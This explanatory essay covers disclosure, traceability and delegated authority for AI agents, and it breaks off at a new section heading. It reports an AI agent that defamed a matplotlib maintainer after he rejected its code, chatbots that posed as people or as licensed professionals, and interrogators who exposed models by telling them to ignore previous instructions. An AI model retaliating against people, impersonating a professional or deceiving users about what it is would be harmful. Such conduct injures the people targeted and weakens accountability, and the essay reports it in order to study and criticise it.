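# Labelling AI agents as synthetic, tracing their actions and binding their authority to a principal

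## What it means to classify an AI agent as synthetic

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages or placing orders, with limited human involvement. Most business conventions for dealing with strangers developed before such agents existed. A supplier who receives an order assumes that a person wrote it, that the person works for the organisation named on it, and that the organisation allowed the purchase. When an agent places the order, the supplier can no longer rely on any of these assumptions.

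"Synthetic" describes an AI system or something produced by one, rather than a human or a human's work. Classifying an agent as synthetic means establishing that it is an AI system and informing whoever deals with it. A label is any signal that conveys this information. A disclosure is a label that a person can perceive, such as a notice or a spoken statement, and a mark is a machine-readable label attached to an output. Labels are the oldest part of the subject. Someone who learns from a label that a caller is a machine still does not know whose machine it is or whether anyone allowed it to act.

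### Three questions about one order

Take a hospital that uses an agent to buy supplies. The agent emails a supplier to ask for a price, phones to settle the delivery date, and then orders goods for €4,200. The hospital has set it a limit of €5,000 per order. The supplier may want to ask three things:

1. Is this a machine?
2. Which agent is it, and who runs it?
3. Who authorised this order?

Attribution means establishing which agent took an action and who runs that agent. Authority binding means tying the action to a permission that others can check and that comes from an identified principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The hospital is the principal here, even if it rents the agent from a software firm that runs it.

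South, Marro and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinctions in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They want third parties to be able to verify that an agent is an AI, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the specific action. Participants in a workshop described in *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) warned of a "traceability crisis", because current log-in and record-keeping practices assume an identifiable human behind every online action.

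Whether an agent is labelled as synthetic, whether its actions can be traced and whether it has authority to act are separate questions. A clearly labelled bot may have no known operator, and a fraudster can easily add the words "I am an automated assistant". A known agent may exceed its permission. If the hospital's agent signed an order for €5,600, the supplier could confirm where the order came from even if nobody had authorised it. An agent can also have permission to act without being identified as a machine. South and colleagues imagine a physician's agent that logs into a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as the physician and opens the whole record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it proposes a diagnosis from the written notes, and the physician overlooks the standard caveat that it did not use everything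 available. If the credentials had stated the agent's limits, the portal could have flagged the video for a human to review.

The people and systems on the receiving end also need different things from each answer.

| | Is it a machine? | Which agent, and who runs it? | Who authorised the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's clerk | A plain statement at the start of the email or call | The hospital's name, and a person there to ring back | Whether the hospital stands behind the order |
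| Supplier's software | A field it can read, so that it applies the right rules | An identifier and a proof it can check without human help | The limit, the permitted goods and the expiry date |
| Later auditor | A record of which messages the agent wrote and which a person wrote | The exact running copy that acted, and who ran it that day | The permission as it stood when the agent ordered, and who gave it |

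The clerk needs answers during the conversation, and the software needs them before it accepts the order. The auditor may need them years later, after the hospital has replaced the agent and the employee who set the limit has left.

### Early proposals

Calls for machines to be recognisable predate the present generation of agents. In September 2010 two British research councils brought together a group of technologists, lawyers, artists and social scientists, who wrote five rules for the people who design, sell and use robots. The group put the rules online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues reprinted them in *Principles of robotics* (2017). Under Rule 4, designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". The group did not object to robots giving an impression of real intelligence, provided that anyone who deals with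 one can "lift the curtain" and find out what it is. They found this rule the hardest to phrase, and left open whether it called for visible bar-codes or a public database.

Under Rule 5, it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. Boden and colleagues noted that Britain has a national register of the keeper of every car, but nobody has to register as the owner of a cat or dog. They thought the car register was the better model, especially where a robot's ownership is not obvious, such as in a school or hospital. None of the rules deals with proof of permission for a single action, which is understandable in a document that treats robots as tools. Bryson (2016), one of the group, later explained their worry in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*. She wrote that people identify with machines so eagerly that companies and governments could exploit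 the confusion, for instance by setting up a robot as the party responsible for what it does.

In *Turing's Red Flag*, Walsh (2015) proposed a law that goes further than letting people find out whether they are dealing with a machine. Designers would have to make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system would have to identify itself at the start of every interaction. The name comes from the British Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. Walsh conceded that the Act restricted vehicles more than safety required and that the railways profited from it, but he thought the public had a right to a warning while a technology was new. He also accepted that his law would have drawbacks, for example for interactive fiction and perhaps for companion robots for the elderly. The law would also cover dealings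 between machines. Walsh argued that a person who sends a bot to negotiate for a car wants the bot to be able to distinguish a dealer from a dealer's bot. The hospital's agent and the supplier's software are in the same position.

California enacted a much narrower version of the idea. The State of California's *CA SB1001*, operative from 1 July 2019, applies to bots, meaning online accounts whose posts or actions are substantially all automated. Section 17941 of the State of California's *2019 California Code* (2019) forbids using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, but only where the user intends to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A user who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. In this original form, the law did not address attribution or authority, so a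 properly labelled bot complied even if its owner was anonymous.

### Why perception no longer settles the matter

When Walsh wrote, a label was mostly a precaution. He acknowledged that few if any people mistook Apple's assistant Siri for a human, and that a couple of questions would expose it. About ten years later, a couple of questions were no longer enough to expose a machine conversing in text.

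In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and both try to pass as the human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) analysed 1,023 such games, played by undergraduates and paid online participants. The interrogator held both conversations on a split screen for up to five minutes and then chose which witness was human. The machine won if it was chosen, so a machine that nobody can tell from a person would win half the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when its instructions gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% with the same persona. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% and LLaMa won 38%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the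 1960s included to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine, won 23%.

These results first appeared in March 2025 in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The journal version adds a repeat with fifteen-minute conversations that interrogators could not end early. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so its newer GPT-5 was given the persona instead. Even when interrogators had three times as long to talk, GPT-5 won 59% of games, against 56% for LLaMa and 17% for ELIZA.

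Most interrogators made small talk, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but a clerk could hardly do either with a customer. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones says people online should be "much less confident that they know they're talking to a human".

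One fair objection is that the models passed only with a persona that the researchers had written. In a Finnish-language test in May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*) instead had the model, ChatGPT 5.2, write its own role instructions. They expected it to fail, because Finnish is scarce in training data and its spoken form differs markedly from the written one. Of the judges' 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on colloquial wording or typing errors were wrong more often than right. The sample is too small to rule out modest skill among the judges, but they are unlikely to have had a dependable one.

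Knowing the other party may not help much either. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that imitated one of the researchers using ten years of private messages. When friends and colleagues of that researcher compared it with a human friend attempting the same imitation, they took the machine for the real person in 7 of 10 rounds. When they compared it with the actual researcher, they did so in 7 of 20. These are too few rounds to distinguish the results from chance, but a clerk who has dealt with the same hospital buyer for years should not count on recognising the buyer's style. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests on six tasks with 37 AI agents, and finds that the gap between humans and machines is closing.

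It is harder for an AI agent to pass as human in a phone call. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, played recorded conversations, most of them under a minute long, to 397 people. Listeners judged nine voice systems from 2025 to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, against 87% for real English speakers and 70% for Chinese speakers. The systems' speech made sense, but its rhythm, hesitation and emotional tone revealed that it was synthetic. Listeners did worse with shorter, scripted speech. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, gave 22 listeners sixteen openings of scam calls, half of them synthetic, with "ums" written into all the scripts. Listeners classified 37.5% correctly. Most listeners took six of the eight synthetic clips for human and five of the eight human clips for synthetic. The study is small and its listeners could not talk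 back, but the errors in both directions matter because a clerk who judges callers by ear will also hang up on real people.

People also seem to be quickly losing the ability to recognise AI agents on video. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), published in June, 80.5% of people who talked to video agents from the companies HeyGen and Tavus recalled noticing within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI. In October, Tavus announced a new model that 26 of 54 people took for human in a one-minute video call, compared with 2.4% for its previous system, according to 上观新闻's *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026).

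The supplier also cannot rely on a chatbot to recognise AI callers. Agarwal reported in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (2026) that seven chatbots acting as judges caught only three AI participants in 98 tests. Li and colleagues found that nine general-purpose models also judged speech poorly, although a detector they trained for the task did well. Even a flawless detector could establish only whether the caller is a machine, because the sound of a voice does not show which organisation runs the agent or how much it may spend.

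### Keys, signatures and tokens

That evidence has to come with the message, and four pieces of ordinary computing carry most of it.

Metadata is data about other data. An email's metadata includes the sender's address, the time and often the name of the program that sent it. A field containing "written by an AI agent" would also be metadata. Software can read such a field immediately, but anyone who can edit the message can usually edit the field.

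A key pair is two very large numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The keys are mathematically related, but nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

A digital signature uses both keys. The hospital's system computes a short value from the text of the order and the hospital's private key, and sends that value with the order. The supplier's software then checks the value against the text and the hospital's public key. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced the value from exactly this text, so it fails if someone changes €4,200 to €42,000 on the way. A successful check does not show that the order was within the limit or that no thief has copied the key. It also does not show that the key belongs to the hospital, which the supplier must confirm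 through a source it trusts. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) made an early link between signatures and the British robot rules. It proposed a publicly readable log for AI systems in which every entry and every change is signed.

An access token is a string of characters that a service accepts as evidence of permission. When someone lets a calendar program read their appointments, they normally approve the request once, and the program receives a token to present each time it connects. The token can allow reading but not deleting, or expire after an hour, and the owner can cancel it without changing a password. For purchases, South and colleagues prefer this kind of arrangement, with a spending limit that the booking service enforces, to giving an agent a credit card number and asking it to keep to a budget. Many tokens work for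 whoever holds them, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires or the owner cancels it.

### Persistent and tamper-resistant labels

A label is persistent if it survives copying, hand-over and time. Suppose the hospital's agent ends its email with a line saying that an AI system wrote it. The clerk pastes the order into the supplier's stock system without that line. On the phone, the agent tells the clerk that it is an AI system, but the clerk then passes the call to a colleague who didn't hear this. Two years later, the auditor finds an order with no record of either disclosure. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology workshop wanted identity markers and records of custody that "travel with an agent" from one system to the next. They judged present methods, including metadata about origin, too brittle for actions that are fast and hard to reverse.

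A label is tamper-resistant if its design prevents or exposes removal, alteration and forgery. The line at the foot of the email is not tamper-resistant, since anyone can delete it, reword it or type it under a message of their own. A signature exposes alteration and makes forgery impractical for anyone without the private key. Whether it exposes removal depends on the recipient's rules, because the supplier will notice a missing signature only if it expects every order from the hospital to carry one. Tamper resistance also does not guarantee persistence, since a signed field that nobody can alter unnoticed still disappears when the clerk takes a screenshot of the order.

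## How uncertainty about an agent's nature causes harm

When an AI agent's label is lost or was never attached, people have to guess whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. Most wrong guesses are harmless, as when a customer thanks a chatbot for its patience. A wrong guess can cause harm when someone relies on it, for example by believing a stranger's life story or changing their medication. Harm can also occur when people know they are dealing with a machine but not whose it is.

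### A machine taken for a member of the public

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In April 2025 the moderators told the forum's 3.8 million users about an "unauthorized experiment" on them, as Ho reported in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). A team from the University of Zurich had posted AI-generated replies from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025 to see whether the replies could change people's minds, according to Willison in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The accounts posted more than a thousand of these comments without disclosing that a machine had written them, although the forum's rules forbid AI-generated comments. The bots' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black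 man opposed to Black Lives Matter, as 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

Readers have to take a story about an assault on trust, although they can check an argument without knowing who made it. Those who believe the story give more weight to the opinion that comes with it and may reply with painful experiences of their own. Several online accounts can also make a fringe position look popular. Five accounts that take the same side look like five people who reached the same view separately, but one team may have produced all five.

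PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, measured by the "deltas" that forum members award to comments that change their minds. The figure probably overstates what good arguments alone could do, because the bots were compared with whoever happened to comment, not with people trying equally hard to persuade, and some of their success may have come from the invented biographies. Still, researchers who studied romance scams found a similar advantage for chatbots in private conversations.

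The Zurich team apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. They had a point, since people who know about a test may argue differently. They had also screened the comments for harmful content before posting them. The moderators were not persuaded, and pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the same forum without experimenting on people who had not consented, as Engadget reported in *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). They also wrote that "people do not come here to discuss their views with AI."

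The university at first defended its approval of the study, though it indicated that the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It then promised to review how it assesses such projects, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company was considering legal action, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The clearest harm was to the forum, whose members had gone there to argue with people and now have reason to doubt every moving personal story they read.

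### A machine taken for a professional or an official

Patients usually cannot judge a diagnosis for themselves, so they rely on the licence of the person who gives it. A state grants that licence after checks, hears complaints about the holder and can take the licence away. A chatbot that claims to be licensed gains the same trust without any of those protections.

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users create fictional characters and talk to them. A state investigator had opened an account and chosen a character called Emilie, described on the service as a doctor of psychiatry. According to the state, Emilie claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number. The company responded that its characters are fictional and that it displays disclaimers saying so. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, had already opened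 an investigation of Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio in August 2025. He said that chatbots on such services had impersonated licensed mental health professionals and invented qualifications.

The patient in the Pennsylvania case was an investigator, so the case documents a false claim but not an injury. It also suggests that labelling the character as software would not be enough. Most Character.AI users know they are talking to software, and someone in distress could read an accurate notice saying so and still believe that a licensed service stands behind the character. To be useful here, a label would also have to correct the claim about qualifications.

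People who impersonate officials exploit the same kind of trust. The FBI warned in May 2025 that criminals were sending AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials to build rapport with targets and then get into their personal accounts. A listener who recognises the name and the voice has little reason to ask whether a machine is speaking.

### Harm that nobody can trace

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a platform that gives agents lasting memory and broad permissions. Its change cut the time for one small operation from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the project had reserved the task for human contributors. The agent then searched through his past work and published a post of about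 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". A second post from the agent's account, *Two Hours of War* by crabby-rathbun (2026), records these steps under the heading "Counterattack". It compares the agent's 36% speed-up with a 25% speed-up by Shambaugh that the project had accepted.

Shambaugh knew that his attacker was an AI agent, and says this spared him the fear that an obsessive person might come after him. But he could not find out who ran it, so he had nobody to ask for a correction and nobody to sue. The agent kept submitting code to other projects.

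The operator eventually contacted Shambaugh, but anonymously. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" in whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. The file that defined its personality included the line "Don't stand down." The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but did not explain why the agent kept running for six days afterwards.

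Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. His best evidence is a record showing that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours in. No human keeps that up, so a program was almost certainly at work. But the record does not rule out that someone typed an instruction during those hours, and Shambaugh notes that the operator was able to do so.

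By then the post had persuaded some readers. About a quarter of those who commented on the dispute took the agent's side, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent's account on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work, is no longer active. The operator has never given a name, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the deployer as unknown.

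People have always been able to write nasty posts anonymously, but an agent makes it easier, and an operator can run many copies at once. When the magazine Ars Technica covered the affair, it published quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The magazine retracted the article and its reporter apologised. Readers knew whom to be angry with, and Shambaugh cites this as an example of reputation working as it should. With the agent, by contrast, no one's reputation was at stake. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) call this a governance gap, in which people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse.

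### An agent taken for its user's browser

An agent can also be invisible to the system it deals with, because it works through a customer's own software. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for the user. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how it works:

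1. The browser, which runs on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for the next step.
4. The Assistant carries out that step in the browser, which contacts Amazon again.

Amazon's servers communicate only with the customer's browser, which is logged in to the customer's account. Browsers normally send a "user-agent string", a short text that names the software making the request. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). User-agent strings are also easy to fake, which is one reason engineers have turned to signed web requests.

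A shop that cannot distinguish agents from customers cannot set separate rules for agents. It is doubtful that Amazon suffered much beyond that. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer, and it raised security concerns. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the appeals court considered the argument about customers weak and abstract and the security concerns unconvincing. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It runs its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall* mentions critics who fear that disclosure rules will shield it from competition.

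The legal dispute is largely about whose permission counts. Perplexity says that an agent inherits its user's permissions. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian statute. In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon an injunction on the grounds that the Assistant needed Amazon's authorisation as well as the customer's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

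On 4 August the appeals court threw out the injunction. The anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" gains access to a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so the person who had gained access was the customer. The judges did not decide between the two sides' analogies (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). Perplexity had likened the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address form, and Amazon had pointed out that Perplexity itself compared it to an efficient human shopper.

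The judges limited their decision to these two statutes and to how this agent works. They left open claims in contract and tort, and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's users if, in law, they are the ones who gained access. They could face claims for breaking terms that few of them have read.

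The appeals court rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns which machines contacted Amazon and is correct, the decision of 4 August loses its factual basis.

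Amazon had begun blocking another assistant, Meta's Muse, the evening before. It complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' log-in details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon recognised Muse without Meta's help, so a site can sometimes detect an agent that does not identify itself. But Amazon's earlier technical blocks had failed to keep out Comet.

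Who wins makes little difference to record-keeping. Suppose the hospital's agent placed its €4,200 order through an employee's browser in the same way. The supplier's records would contain only the employee's log-in. An auditor later trying to find out whether a person or a program had chosen the goods would have to rely on the hospital's own records, if it had kept any.

### A person taken for a machine

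People can also pose as AI agents. Moltbook, a social network that opened in early 2026, is meant for AI agents only. Some of its posts drew wide attention as examples of what agents do when left to themselves, though people faked much of this behaviour. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes a "huge amount" of human activity on the site presented as AI behaviour. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University that attributed about 54% of Moltbook's activity to humans posing as bots. He adds that it is unclear whether these people wrote the posts themselves or told their agents what to write. The security company Wiz found in February 2026 that the site could not check whether an account belonged to an agent or a person with a script.

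People who took the posts at face value got a false idea of what agents can do, which matters if they write policy or buy products. The more serious risk is that people will blame machines for their own decisions. A manager can turn down a claim, or a blogger can smear a rival, and then say that an agent did it. The bioethicist Adam Schiavi calls this "responsibility laundering" in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, published in March 2026.

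The matplotlib affair may be an example. Shambaugh estimates a one in four chance that a person ordered, approved or wrote the attack, in which case the story of the unsupervised agent is an excuse. Nobody else can check this, because the operator is anonymous and only the operator has the full logs. The agent's account also defended the operator in a GitHub comment, arguing that a boss who gives guidance only after an employee has misbehaved is less responsible than one who urged restraint beforehand. Most people would hold the first boss more responsible. Companies have tried a similar excuse for false statements by their chatbots, with little success in court.

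Rule-makers tend to overlook people who falsely blame a bot for their own actions, because they assume that people only lie by passing bots off as human. Anyone can easily claim that a bot did something, so that claim needs as much proof as a claim to be human before it reduces anyone's blame.

### The case for a standing duty

California's original bot law applied only where someone meant to deceive a customer or a voter. Several writers want a broader duty that would require an agent to be identifiable at all times, whatever its operator intends.

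The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known argument that machines passing as people cause harm in "The Problem With Counterfeit People", an essay published in *The Atlantic* in May 2023. He compared such machines to forged money. The person who accepts a forged banknote is cheated, but forgeries also make everyone warier of genuine notes, and enough of them can collapse an economy. Dennett thought that counterfeit people could similarly destroy the trust that conversation and democratic politics depend on. He also thought that people could not protect themselves by being more careful, because humans automatically treat anything that talks sensibly as though it had a mind, and whoever controls such machines can exploit this habit.

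Dennett wanted governments to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them on, with heavy penalties, including for executives of technology companies. He also suggested watermarking AI output so that phones and computers could detect it and warn their users, much as copiers and scanners detect a pattern on many banknotes and block copying.

The Turing tests of 2025 and 2026 support Dennett's doubts about unaided judgement, and the Zurich experiment is close to what he feared. His comparison with money is imperfect, because a forged note is worth nothing once detected, whereas an AI-written answer may still be correct and useful. His proposal also deals only with machines that pass as people, so it leaves out MJ Rathbun, which never passed as a person but harmed its target anyway.

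Another argument is that only people and organisations can answer for what happens, so every agent must be traceable to one of them. Schiavi argues that after a harmful act, an agent can produce an apology or a list of reasons, but it cannot bear a punishment, repair the damage or ask for forgiveness. Medical ethicists use the term "moral residue" for the sense of responsibility that stays with a clinician after a hard decision, even a justified one. Schiavi thinks somebody must also carry this for an agent's actions, and that the agent cannot.

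His remedy has four parts:

- An "authority envelope" sets out what the agent may do, to whom, with what data, and when it must stop or ask. Permission to "use email" would be too vague. Permission to send certain kinds of message to certain recipients for a stated purpose would do.
- A "human-of-record", a publicly named person, authorises the envelope and answers for the agent, even when it acts outside the envelope.
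- "Interrupt authority" gives that person an absolute right to pause or disable the agent, without a penalty from their institution.
- An "answerability chain" makes it possible to trace any action back to the person who authorised it.

The proposal would have changed a good deal in the case of MJ Rathbun. The operator told the agent to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work often, but set no limit on what it could write about named people, so there was no real envelope. A publicly named operator would also have had a strong motive to read the post about Shambaugh, or at least to take it down. But the proposal depends on operators being willing to register, and those who cause the worst harm will not be, unless websites refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Shambaugh makes the related point that no AI company can step in when people run open models on their own computers.

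The other weak point is that a named person may take the blame for a system they barely control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Schiavi tries to prevent this by insisting that the person have real authority. That is easier for a hobbyist with one agent than for a hospital that rents an agent from a software firm, which rents the model from somebody else. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology workshop thought that builders, integrators, platforms and users all shape what an agent does. Several favoured deciding in advance who is responsible for each stage, so that each party can price its risk and take precautions.

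Hadfield and her co-authors think agents should have to identify themselves only on some occasions, with stricter checks for more consequential actions, much as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They would also let an agent carry a code, like a car's number plate, that reveals its principal only when someone has good reason to ask. Schiavi would instead have a person publicly named. Keeping the name private seems better for ordinary use, since someone who sends an agent to buy medicine or ask about a debt has good reasons not to publish their name. The case for such privacy is weaker when an agent addresses the public, as MJ Rathbun did.

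### An openly synthetic minister

Albania offers a test of how much disclosing that an agent is an AI achieves by itself. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a member of the government. Diella had begun as an assistant on the state's public services website. Rama said it would take over decisions on public tenders and so make them free of corruption. Although Diella appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress, nobody could mistake it for a human minister, because the point of the announcement was that it is a machine.

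It is much less clear who answers for Diella's decisions. A human minister can face questions in parliament, resign or go to prison. The decree that set up the new government made Rama formally responsible for Diella's creation and operation. But Reuters reported at the time that the government had not explained what human oversight Diella would have, or how it would deal with the risk of someone manipulating the system. A company that lost a tender would need to know who had set the criteria, who could have changed the result and whether an official had approved it, and it could not learn this just from knowing that the prime minister is responsible for Diella.

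In December 2025, Albanian prosecutors had the head and deputy head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The suspicion concerned the officials' conduct, not the software, but it undercut the idea that an incorruptible machine removes the need to watch the people around it. In Schiavi's terms, Albania has a named person but no visible chain from that person to a particular decision.

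### Does the source matter if the advice is good?

One objection to such a duty is that the soundness of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If a doctor's agent spots a dangerous drug interaction, the patient should want to know about it and need not care who noticed it. MJ Rathbun's account made this complaint about matplotlib: "No technical review. Purely based on contributor identity." A label might itself do harm by leading people to ignore good advice out of prejudice.

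The objection is strongest when the recipient can check the work. Anyone with the right tools can time a piece of code, and a reader can follow a proof or look up a quotation. The objection is weak for testimony. When a bot on r/changemyview claimed to have survived an assault, the only evidence was the claim itself, which was false. A diagnosis falls between the two, because another doctor could check it but the patient cannot. So does a promise to deliver on Tuesday, which is worth something only if someone can be held to it.

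People may also want more from an exchange than a good result. Matplotlib's maintainers keep some easy tasks for newcomers to learn from, and an agent that finishes one in minutes defeats that purpose, even if its code runs fast. Shambaugh also told the agent that much of the work on the library needs a person to look at the results, because the library makes charts for people to view. In a public debate, the number of people who hold a view matters as well as their arguments, and a thousand well-argued comments from one operator still represent only that operator's opinion.

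The objection is right only that labelling should be proportionate. Nobody needs a notice on a corrected spelling mistake, and requiring one would teach people to ignore notices. But this is an argument only against labels that recipients must read, not against being able to trace the source later if the fast new code turns out to contain a security hole.

### Work that is partly human

A second difficulty is that human and machine work are often hard to separate. The Zurich researchers reviewed their bots' comments before posting them. MJ Rathbun's personality file contains lines with human spelling mistakes next to lines that read like AI text, and the operator could not say when some of the lines had appeared. A customer shopping with Comet states the aim, Perplexity's servers choose the steps, and the customer's browser carries them out. If the only labels are "human" and "AI", one could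 defend either in each of these cases. And if everyone who uses a spelling checker or a drafting tool has to add a label, it will soon appear on everything and readers will learn nothing from it.

This is a good argument against labels that try to measure how much of a text a machine wrote. Software cannot measure that share reliably, and the share is a poor guide to the risk. Someone who orders a smear with a one-sentence prompt is still mostly to blame for it, even though the machine wrote most of the words.

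It is a weaker argument against a duty for agents, because the relevant facts are usually clear even when the authorship is not. Those facts are whether the agent can send a message or place an order without a person approving that step, and who is responsible if it does. A person reviewed the Zurich comments, so the team was plainly answerable for all of them, but readers were still entitled to know that the assault survivor did not exist. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to reply without asking, so it was acting as an agent regardless of who wrote each line of its personality file. For the hospital, a useful record would state that the agent drafted the order and whether an employee approved it.

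Some cases are borderline, such as an employee who approves two hundred orders an hour without reading them. A label that credits a human decision would be misleading in this case, and a manager might prefer it for that reason. The remedy is to record what the person saw and did, since their name alone proves little.

### Could a label wrong the machine?

The last objection concerns future AI systems, which some philosophers think might have moral standing, meaning that their interests would count for their own sake, as a person's or an animal's do. If so, making them announce that they are artificial might resemble making members of a despised group wear a badge. MJ Rathbun's post used the language of prejudice, and some readers found the post persuasive.

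A label describes what something is and who runs it, while moral standing depends on other facts, such as whether the thing can suffer. The label "This is an AI system acting for the hospital" would be true whether or not the system had experiences. Whether an agent can be held responsible also doesn't settle whether it has moral standing. Schiavi may well be right that an agent cannot answer for its acts, but infants and animals cannot answer for theirs either, and people still owe them care. Someone could therefore accept his whole proposal and remain undecided about whether agents can be harmed.

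The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in "AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status" (*Patterns*, 2023) that designers should make a system's appearance and behaviour match its actual moral standing. A chatbot without feelings, for example, should not beg its user to stay. Likewise, if a system did deserve moral concern, its makers should not give it a bland interface that leads people to treat it as a mere object. Where experts cannot tell whether a system would deserve moral concern, Schwitzgebel would prefer that companies not build it, because any way of treating it might turn out to be a serious mistake.

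A label should therefore state an agent's origin without claiming anything about whether it has feelings. A notice that reads "I am only a program and have no feelings" includes a disputed claim. Most people would accept that claim for present systems, but a law that made every agent repeat it would be hard to correct if the evidence changed.

The comparison with a badge is still partly right, because people can misuse an accurate label. If agents ever had interests of their own, a society that could identify them all could also mistreat them all, though it would need to identify them to protect them too. Hadfield and her colleagues mention that some people would grant AI agents legal personhood for their wellbeing. Such a law would have to specify which agent it protected, including when an operator had made a thousand copies.

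## What the law requires an AI agent to disclose

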